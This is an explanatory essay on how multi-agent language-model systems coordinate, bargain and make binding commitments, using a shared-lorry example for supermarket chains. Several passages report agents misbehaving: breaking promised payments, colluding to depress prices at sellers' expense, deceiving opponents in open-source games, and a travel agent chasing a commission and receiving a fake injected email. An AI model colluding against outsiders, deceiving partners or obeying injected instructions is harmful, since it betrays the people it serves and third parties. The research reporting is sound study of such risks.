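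One of Han's tasks has twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, each with a clue such as "the answer is neither K nor E." Under Han's rules, four workers get four different cards each, and no worker's cards are enough to identify the answer. The workers write down what each card says in a fixed form. Software checks each record against the card that the worker saw and puts the valid records into one table. A final call to the model then reads the table and answers. Using these rules, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had the same number of calls but no such rules.

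The gain depended on how many of the important clues reached the table. When three workers had two cards each, the cards on the table never narrowed the answer to one, and the system was right 26% of the time. When three workers had four cards each, the cards on the table left only one possible answer in 94% of trials, and accuracy was 96%. When the workers together covered all sixteen cards, both figures were 100%. Han does not conclude that small models reason better than large ones. A larger model can make better use of the cards it sees, but it can't deduce what is on a card it isn't shown.

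Checking matters as well as routing. In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, so a vote among the agents only reinforced the mistake. Checking each report against its source let the 8B system beat the 70B one by 68 points. The check must cover a report's content as well as its format. When Han planted a single false report in the correct format, a system that compared reports with the original record scored 50 points higher than one that checked only the format.

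Rules like these also add steps, and the extra steps might help by themselves. To test this, Han kept the steps and broke the information they relied on. In one task, for example, public credentials show which agent is an expert in which subject, so that the system can send each question to the right one. In the control version, the credentials are useless. The part of the improvement that comes from the credentials is then

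(gain from the rules with working credentials) − (gain from the rules with broken credentials).

If the rules add 40 points with working credentials and 35 with broken ones, the credentials account for only 5 of those points. Some of Han's rules did poorly on this kind of test. In a task where newer records replaced older ones, a rule to keep the public record up to date scored 15 points with two models and 30 with a third, but only the 30-point result was clearly above zero.

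Stronger models made some of the rules unnecessary. Han gave three more advanced models the raw information in the expertise task, the record-keeping task and a third task about misleading reports. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. They helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less, and they added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any of the three tasks, because the model could already work out what the rules were meant to supply. These tests used only ten pairs of runs for each model and task, but the result is plausible, and models have improved since. Operators should retest the rules whenever they change the model. Rules that bring scattered facts together should last longer, because better reasoning can't replace facts the model never receives.

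### Telling missing facts from weak reasoning

An operator can separate these causes by giving one agent all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares agents that have all the facts with agents that each have some of them, and suggests two thresholds. If agents with all the facts are right less than about 80% of the time, the task is too hard for them. If agents with only some of the facts are right more than about 20% of the time before they talk, the missing facts probably weren't decisive.

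Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, add a step between these two. They tested 32 models on three versions of a small maze task. In the first, one agent had the whole map. In the second, one agent had two copies of the map, each with a different half of the squares hidden. In the third, two agents running the same model had one copy each and had to agree on every move. A drop in performance from the first version to the second shows that the model has trouble combining scattered facts. A drop from the second to the third shows that it has trouble working with a partner, since the pair has the same facts and the same model as the single agent. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone.

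In one failed pair, the first agent gave positions as row then column and the second read them as column then row. The start and the goal were on the diagonal, where both readings give the same square, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first. The purchasing agents made the same kind of mistake with the lorry timetable.

### When talking helps

Simply letting agents talk is the most obvious remedy, and sometimes it is enough. In the stag hunt, a standard game about trust, hunters do best if they all go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after it while anyone else chases a hare gets nothing. In the four-player version in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), each hunter gets 10 if all four choose the stag, and a hunter who chooses the hare always gets 3. Choosing the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 0.3. If each of them chooses the stag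 independently with probability p, this means

p³ > 0.3, so p > 0.67.

A hunter who is only 60% sure of each partner should take the hare, even though everyone would prefer the stag.

As with the shared lorry, a message can solve this, because a hunter gains nothing by lying about its plan. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which groups of four different models played a stag hunt. Without messages, they never cooperated. When each agent could send one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%.

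The coding agents in *CooperBench* spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of clashing edits but did not significantly increase the number of tasks they completed. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines and much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but still failed because they never discussed what values their parts should use.

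CooperBench classifies 50 failed runs by cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and communication breakdowns, such as an unanswered question, for only 26%. More messages would probably not have helped in most of these cases. Agents worked on separate copies of the code and couldn't easily check each other's claims, so the paper suggests having them paste the relevant code as proof.

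Newer models still have this problem. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on planning physical tasks and includes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found that messages usually help but only partly make up for the loss of a shared view of the situation. Human groups have a similar weakness. Han cites a review of 65 experiments, which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone already knows than facts that only one member has. *Consilience* (2026) argues that groups of language models repeat many of these failures, and that a system should actively draw out unshared facts instead of just letting agents talk.

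### Better messages and enforced rules

The opening message seems to matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues scored pairs of agents by how far they got through the maze, with 1 for reaching the goal. Two copies of the weaker model GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. Even when o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then took over, the result improved substantially. That message couldn't give away the route, because o3 had seen only half the map. In it, o3 listed everything it could see, explained how it was numbering the squares and asked for the missing ones. o3 helped less when it joined a conversation that two weak models had started, perhaps because it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style.

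CooperBench supports the same conclusion. Edits clashed in 29% of cases when an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 52% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the plan reduced clashes, because agents that plan early may also be better in other ways. But an operator can test this with little effort by writing a standard opening message for every agent to fill in.

Another option is to turn agreements into rules that software enforces. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let teams of coding agents propose rules after something went wrong, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. Once a team adopts a rule, the software applies it to every agent, including those that join later. On 47 CooperBench tasks, two agents under Relic completed 28 and a single agent with the same model completed 26, whereas pairs in the benchmark's own set-up had done worse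 than a single agent. Relic therefore removed the disadvantage of working as a pair, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that two agents are better than one.

Du and colleagues also tested whether agents need rules to be enforced or only need to know them. They gave new agents the rules that an earlier team had developed. The new agents' software passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when the agents could read them, and 41% when software also enforced them. More than half of the improvement came from reading the rules, so it is sensible to try a written list first.

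Earlier research gave less reason to expect simple fixes to work. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven popular systems for combining agents and, as *ToMAS* (2026) recounts, traced most failures to poor specifications and coordination rather than to weak models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, adds that small changes to prompts or protocols did not fix these failures. This is compatible with the gains from Relic, which changes how the whole team works, but it fits less well with Yadav and colleagues' results, where three lines of instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Those instructions probably worked because the game, unlike most real work, has one obvious best policy that fits into three lines.

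### Coordinating without messages

Agents sometimes have to coordinate without talking, because the connection is down or an operator has forbidden messages to prevent collusion. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without messages. Each agent knows only the rules and that the other players are running the same model. The instructions tell it to maximise its own reward.

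Their score compares the players' total payoff with what they would get in equilibrium. If the total is a, the equilibrium total is N and the best possible total is O, the score is

(a − N) / (O − N)

as long as a is at least N. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the supermarket example. Mutual defection gives a total of 2 and mutual cooperation gives 4, so two agents that defect score 0 and two that cooperate score 1. If only one cooperates, the total is 3 and the score is 0.5. When a game has several equilibria in which the players behave alike, N is the worst of them, so a score just above zero is not very impressive.

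The two frontier models did well in most of the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible total in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that an agent facing a copy of itself can expect the copy to reason the same way and make the same choice, which makes cooperating better than defecting. An agent has no such reason to trust a different model, so the result may not carry over to four chains that use different suppliers.

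Thinking alike is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. If two lorries both give way, for example, both will wait. Several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, in games where players gain by choosing different options. An operator can solve this problem with very little information, for instance by numbering the agents and letting the lower number go first.

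Models did badly in games between two teams of two or three agents. When each agent had two options, most models scored below zero in several kinds of game, and with three options nearly all of them did so in nearly every kind. Sinishaw and colleagues ran these games only with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, because frontier models would have cost too much, so the results don't show that teams of frontier models would fail.

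Extra reasoning may not help agents agree on an arbitrary choice. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. For example, two people who have to choose the same number from 1 to 100 often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100, although random guesses would match only 1% of the time. The models were about as good as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge mattered more. Two open models did no better when they reasoned for longer. One of them often wrote a long justification and then chose the first answer on the list, which didn't help because each list was in a different random order. Asking models to choose the answer that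 was most culturally relevant to people worked much better, raising their results to the human level or above.

These experiments also matter for restrictions. If copies of a strong model can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without communicating, blocking messages may not end the truce over farm prices, at least when several chains use the same model.

### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose the lorry operator finds that the four chains' agents rarely share lorries. Before changing anything, it should work out how much sharing was possible by running a week of past orders through a simple program that combines loads whenever they fit. It should also run the agents on those orders several times, because results vary by chance. With sharing automated, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 154 tasks over five runs, but that average was still uncertain by about 30 either way.

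The first test automates each side in turn. Software first proposes the shared loads while the agents only accept or refuse. Then the agents propose while software accepts every load that fits. If sharing rises sharply only in the second version, the agents are turning down or ignoring good offers. That may be unwillingness, but o3-mini's results show why the operator should check whether the agents are also neglecting other work, and should keep the number of automated offers close to normal. If sharing rises when software makes the proposals, the agents were failing to look for partners. In either case, the operator may be able to keep the automation and do nothing more.

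Next, the operator supplies the missing information. It gives every agent the full timetable and all four chains' orders in one format, using old orders to avoid revealing anything sensitive. As a control, it repeats the test with orders from the wrong week, which are just as long but useless. If only the correct orders help, the system needs to route information better. The operator should also give all the information to a single agent and ask it to plan all the loads. If that agent plans badly too, the task is too hard for the model, and paying the agents to share will not help.

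If the agents have the facts and still don't share, the operator pays them to share. The payment has to be larger than what an agent gains by going alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that gain is 1, so agents offered 0.5 would still do better by defecting, and their refusal wouldn't show whether they have the skill to cooperate. The operator can also try telling the agents that sharing matters, without paying them, since that alone may be enough. If only payment works, the agents could have cooperated all along but had a reason not to, and a contract between the chains might achieve the same result for less money.

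Changing the model should come last, because a new model may differ in skill, disposition and habits at once, so an improvement wouldn't show which one had caused the problem. The operator may not control this choice, since each chain chooses its own agent. If the chains switch, the operator should first replace one agent and then all four, because a model that works well with copies of itself may do worse with other models. It should then repeat the tests with each rule and payment switched off in turn, because the new model may not need them.

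## Improving commitment and bargaining

Suppose the lorry operator's tests show that the chains' agents have all the facts and know how to share a lorry, but still mark every order as urgent unless someone pays them to stop. Each agent is right that it earns more by defecting, so the operator has to change how much an agent earns by defecting rather than give it more information.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent: repeated play with the same partner, reputation, a mediator and a contract. Unlike a capability cap, they leave agents able to defect, and unlike a subsidy, they need no outside money. Talk alone, or one agent's unconditional promise to cooperate, would still leave the other better off defecting.

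### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents A and B get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose they play every day, and after each day there is a chance d that they will play again. Both follow a strict rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. If both keep cooperating, A expects a total of

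2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2 / (1 − d).

If A defects today, it gets 3 now and 1 on every later day, which adds up to

3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d / (1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least one half. If d is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. The threat is credible because once both agents expect daily defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. But cooperation lasts only if the agents don't know which day is the last. If they knew, they would defect on that day, since no later day remains for punishment. They would then have no reason to cooperate on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

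In a large network, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. Reputation lets other agents punish a cheat on the victim's behalf, but they need a lot of information to do so. Suppose C defects against B. If B is known to cheat, C is punishing it, and others should keep cooperating with C. If B has always been honest, C is the cheat. An onlooker that sees only C's move can't tell the difference, and if onlookers treat punishers as cheats, few agents will want to punish. One solution is to give an agent a bad reputation only if it defects against partners in good standing. To apply this rule, agents have to see what a partner did, which agents it did it to, and what those agents had done before.

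A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to play for them. It announces its plan in advance. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. A can now delegate, cooperate or defect, and so can B. A's payoffs are:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
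| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. The mediator only needs both agents to trust that it will follow its plan; it doesn't need the power to fine anyone.

Under a contract, an agent that defects while the other cooperates pays the cooperator an agreed amount t, and nobody pays anything if both cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So when t is more than 1, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. With t = 1.5, for example, a lone defector and the cooperator each get 1.5. Once both have signed, A doesn't have to guess what B will do, which makes the contract more robust than the other three arrangements.

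Getting both players to sign is a separate problem. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, show that binding promises of payment can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But they also cite an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie that when every player can write its own promises, a player may do better with promises other than the ones that support cooperation, because it can use payments to steer the others. Tewolde and colleagues deal with this by having all the players accept or reject a single contract.

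### Why bad outcomes remain possible

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can work in a very wide range of games. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, adding any one of the arrangements creates a new equilibrium in which the players get that outcome's payoffs. Repeated play and reputation do this only if another round is likely enough, and reputation also needs the fuller kind of history. The proof uses the same idea as the rule of permanent defection. Everyone follows the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. For a contract, departing from the plan includes refusing to sign.

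Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. If B will defect every day no matter what A does, A's best reply is to defect every day too. If B defects without using the mediator, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If B rejects every contract, A gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem therefore guarantees only that agents can cooperate without acting against their own interests, and experiments are needed to find out whether they will.

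### What six models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small open model, Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played every match-up, including games against copies of themselves. In games with mediators or contracts, each agent first proposed a design, then the agents voted and played under the winning design.

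The models played four social dilemmas, starting with the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players can each pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally, so a player gets back only half of each unit they put in. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. The seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

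Without any of the four arrangements, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games. The frontier models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested often did better in single-round games, but they had information that they were playing copies of themselves.

The table shows the average share of the possible gain that players collected. Zero means they did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The simpler reputation system shows a partner's recent rounds, and the fuller one also shows what that partner's earlier partners had done.

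| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Fuller reputation | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Simpler reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repeated play | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts did best on average, but mostly because of the public goods game. Repeated play, mediators and contracts gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated play did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so small differences may be due to chance.

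An average of 80% also doesn't mean everyone gained. Contracts move points between players, and a player can sign a bad one. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Both figures are very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

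Reputation was the most disappointing approach. The fuller version did worse than the simpler one, although only the fuller version gives agents the information they need to tell punishers from cheats. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Their reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation. Showing them fewer past rounds helped, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. People seem to do better with reputation. In an earlier experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, people tended to give more when a stranger would return the favour than when the recipient would.

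### What happens when better-scoring models spread

Users will tend to switch to whichever model earns them the most. To see where this would lead, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that scored above average gained share and the rest lost it.

With no mechanism, the players' share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%, because the more cooperative models lost points to the others and died out. With repeated play it rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators or contracts it rose to almost 100%. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation. Under these three mechanisms, cooperating earned more points, so the models that failed to cooperate disappeared. Some of them had done well at first by exploiting weaker partners. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B had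 the second-best score in the mixed population and the second-worst once the population had changed.

This result is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will drive out cooperative agents, but the simulation changes only how common each model is. None of the models learns anything new, and no developer builds an agent to exploit the contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents tuned for such purposes to future work.

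### Bargaining over the terms

In CoopEval, agents agree on a contract and then make one simple choice. Real agreements usually take longer to carry out, and one side often has to give something up before it gets anything back. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) introduces a board game called CT-Bench to study this problem. Two players try to cross a four-by-four board between opposite corners. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

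In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves but can break these promises. Depending on the board, both players, only one or neither can reach the goal alone. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself. Without contracts, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they came due. The rate was 1% for Haiku and 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

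The players could then negotiate one of three kinds of contract before moving. In a programmatic trading contract, they agree on who will pay for which squares, another model writes this down in a fixed format, and software makes the payments. A player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero. A natural-language trading contract covers the same kind of deal but leaves it as a conversation. On each turn, a judge model rereads the conversation and decides whether the deal covers the proposed move. In a points contract, a player promises to hand over some of its 20 points if it reaches the goal.

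Programmatic trading contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

The stronger player missed a deal that would have helped both players. Suppose it can finish alone in six moves, for 70 points, and its partner needs help with one square. It could offer to pay for that square if the partner pays for two of the stronger player's squares. If both still finish in six moves, the stronger player gets 75 points and the weaker one gets 65 instead of nothing. To find this deal, the stronger player has to look for a different route that crosses two blue squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to connect the contract with the new routes it made possible. In about half of the trading contracts on these boards,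 each player paid for the same number of squares.

Points contracts are easier to bargain over, but their results were much less equal. On 39% of the boards where only one player could finish alone, the deal gave points to just one of the players. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it finished 7.4 points ahead on average. The form of a contract can therefore affect both who gains from it and how much the two players gain in total.

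Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract in games where each player needed the other's help. Both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with programmatic trading contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, but each player needed help with two, so the players still had to make further trades. They proposed only 1.4 further deals per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under programmatic ones. When players refused a deal under a natural-language contract, they said 94% of the time that the contract made the deal unnecessary, although it often didn't cover all the help they needed.

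The programmatic version may have done better because a written list of squares makes it easier to see what is missing. The chains could also guard against omissions by having software compare each agreement with the orders it is supposed to cover. These results come from one run per board for most of the models. Today's models are stronger and may well read their own contracts more carefully.

### The costs of contracts and payments

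Mediators sometimes work better than contracts. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and the researchers gradually introduced up to 16 agents that always cheated. Compared with communication alone, honest agents earned 29% more with a mediator and 7% less with contracts.

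The main reason was that contracts added work. An agent had to propose a contract for each trade, and its partner had to review and sign it, so many trades never happened. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without them. They breached 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the value of one traded unit. Using the mediator took one step and cost nothing. In CoopEval, by contrast, agents agreed on one contract for the whole game. An operator should therefore prefer one standing agreement that covers a season of orders to a new contract for every lorry. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so their exact ranking is weak evidence.

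They also tried to break the mediated market by writing increasingly harmful instructions for the cheats. The most effective cheats cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as claiming that an agent was saving its best offers for someone else. These cheats reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, but trade continued.

Paying for commitments can also make them less effective. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors. The bank can survive if enough of them leave their money in, but each withdrawal weakens it and gives the others more reason to withdraw. When depositors had no way to make commitments, the bank failed in 77% of runs. In other runs, depositors could commit to leaving their money in, and software blocked withdrawals that broke a commitment. The bank then failed in 46% of runs when it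 paid for commitments, 29% when it asked for them without paying, and 26% when the depositors formed their own coalition.

Whatever the bank promised to pay counted as a debt, so it bought fewer commitments than the coalitions got for free. As in the stag hunt, depositors mainly need to be confident that the others will cooperate, and early commitments can give them that confidence. Across the three financial games that Fu and colleagues tested, 82% of runs succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the money in the first three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of this difference may arise because calmer agents both commit earlier and panic less.

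### Is it the agents or the enforcer?

In CoopEval, the same models captured 7% of the possible gain without contracts and 80% with them, so most of that improvement must have come from the rules rather than from language models getting better at cooperating. The software that ran the game identified every defector and collected every payment without error. CT-Bench and the bank simulation also had perfect enforcement.

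The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* are small neural networks that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If they all commit, the environment carries out the proposals; otherwise, each agent is free to choose any action. During training, each agent accounts for how its proposal affects whether the others commit.

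In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. They refused to commit when a partner proposed to defect. When commitment failed, they almost always defected, so they had learned to use the commitment device without becoming more willing to cooperate in its absence. The bad equilibrium also remained in this game, so the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently.

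Some of what these agents learned counts as bargaining skill. In another game, one player's gain in any round was the other's loss, so no single-round deal could help both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and both benefited. Two chains that both want the six o'clock lorry could similarly alternate days.

Skill also affects outcomes when different models play under the same rules. With mediators in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning collected 87% of the possible gain, while GPT-4o collected only 24%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also had trouble with contracts in the stag hunt, although the other three arrangements solved that game for them. In the bank simulation, Claude Sonnet failed all five runs without coalitions and none with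 them, while one of the two GPT models failed all five either way.

Repeated play is the best evidence of the agents' own skill, because the agents punish each other rather than relying on an outsider. They recovered 59% of the gain. The environment still helped, because partners were certain to meet again and both had an accurate record.

An enforcer makes it in the agents' interest to cooperate, but they still need enough skill to recognise this. An operator can reduce the skill they need by writing a good standard contract, so that the chains' agents only have to recognise that signing it is in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues found that one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate, even when other agents had proposed bad ones.

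### Building an enforcer

The software in the experiments included an enforcer, but in the real world someone has to build one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to road safety, which relies on changes to the road, such as traffic lights and speed cameras, as well as on driver training. For commitments between agents, the paper suggests adapting existing tools such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, and assurance contracts, which take effect only if enough people join, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

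Smart contracts, blockchain programs that make payments automatically, can already bind agents. But they can act only on information that reaches the blockchain, which usually doesn't include things like the condition of strawberries on the dock. Chan and colleagues also warn that an agent that misunderstands its user may bind them to something they never wanted. The same tools can enforce a threat or a price-fixing deal as well as an honest agreement.

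Agents could also commit through their own code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but one extra space in the other program makes it defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early designs as brittle for this reason. Language models can do better than exact matching. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) that they can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Their agents were deceptive as well as cooperative, so reading the code is not a complete safeguard.

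*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter enforcer that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The parties write their agreement as precise conditions. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action meets those conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, and the agent does the hard part without anyone having to trust it.

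In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. A fake email telling the agent to send the passport elsewhere fails in the same way. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases €300 from escrow, and the family can't hold the money back.

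The Airlock is both a commitment device and a cap on what the agent may do. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, but the parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Where a condition needs judgement, such as whether a hotel is good, the parties agree in advance to use a particular model's output. The Airlock will also enforce a badly written contract. So far the scheme covers one agent under one contract, and an agreement among four supermarket chains would need further work.

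All of these enforcers need a way to tell who has defected. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs make this obvious, but the lorry operator can't see whether a chain really needed an order urgently. It can see what the chain ordered, so a workable contract could make a chain pay the others whenever it marks an order as urgent but the goods, such as tinned soup, would keep for another month. This would miss some false claims about perishables such as strawberries and penalise the occasional real shortage of soup, but the operator could apply it without guessing anyone's motives.

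Some agents will have no operator to turn to. Reid and colleagues describe open environments in which agents from unknown owners meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. These agents may have to rely on reputation, the mechanism that did worst in CoopEval. A bad reputation is also easy to escape if an owner can shut down an agent and start another under a new name. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tying agents to a verified person or company. The link could stay private unless something goes wrong, so an honest owner would not have to reveal its identity to every trading partner.

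## When better bargaining and commitment do harm

Because an enforcer can uphold harmful deals as well as honest ones, the lorry operator should check four things before it gives the chains' agents better ways to bargain and bind themselves:

- who is outside the agreement, and whether the agents could gain at their expense
- whether one agent can bind itself to a threat without anyone else's consent
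- what happens if two agents bind themselves to demands that don't fit together
- whether the information that agents need for cooperation also helps them fix prices

### Harms that come with the skill

Dafoe and colleagues raised most of these worries in the same 2020 paper that made the case for cooperative intelligence. The first is that cooperation can harm outsiders. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trade, and bidders who collude in an auction gain at the seller's expense. Societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as sharing answers in an exam.

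The loss to outsiders can be much larger than the gain to the group. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested language models in a game that resembles the chains' purchases from the farms. In one version, each unit is worth 15 to either of two buyers, and the price of every unit equals the total number they buy. If each buyer maximizes its own gain, both buy 5 units at a price of 10 and gain 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. If both cut back to 3.75 units, the price falls to 7.5 and each gains about 28. The agents started at 5 units and reached 3.75 by the fifth round without exchanging messages. Together they gained about 6, while the sellers' revenue fell from 100 to about 56. The sellers' profit would fall by less, because they also produce less. The instructions encouraged cooperation, so the agents might not have done this unprompted.

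The second harm is coercion. An agent that understands what its partner wants also knows what the partner would hate to lose. Practice at sending believable messages helps an agent deceive, and a commitment device makes threats credible as well as promises.

It is also hard to teach agents to cooperate without teaching them to compete and coerce. Repeated play and contracts, for example, rely on the threat of punishment. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has plausibly driven the major advances in cooperation, in evolution and in human history. Training agents in rival teams may therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but it would also make them better at competing.

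Dafoe and colleagues still expected large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that equal gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. This argument works best for skills that only move wealth from one party to another. If both sides get better at destroying things, they have to rely on deterrence. The gains also have to be widely shared, and they aren't if four supermarket chains have skilled agents and the farms have none. The operator could address this by giving the farms agents or a say in the agreement.

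Some tools, such as messages and contracts, are better suited to cooperation than to coercion. An agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it, and a contract needs every signatory's consent, whereas an agent can commit to a threat without anyone else's consent. But the signatories' consent doesn't protect outsiders. For example, firms can all consent to a price-fixing deal that harms their customers.

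### Threats that are only partly credible

Once a target has refused a demand, carrying out the threat usually only costs the threatener money, so a rational target may ignore it. In a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton explains that a threatener can overcome this by committing in advance to carry out the threat. If the commitment is fully credible, the target may give in every time, and the threatener never has to follow through. But Clifton warns that a partial gain in credibility could lead agents to make more threats and cause greater losses overall.

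Suppose chain A threatens to spend 10 on advertisements attacking chain B unless B gives up a delivery slot worth 20 to either chain. The advertisements would cost B either 50 or 25. Only B knows which, and A thinks the two are equally likely. Let c be the chance that A is bound to carry out its threat. B gives in if its expected loss from refusing, 50c or 25c, is more than 20.

| Chance that A is bound | If B would lose 50 | If B would lose 25 | What A does |
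|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B refuses | B refuses | Makes no threat |
| 0.6 | B gives in | B refuses | Makes the threat, and carries it out 30% of the time |
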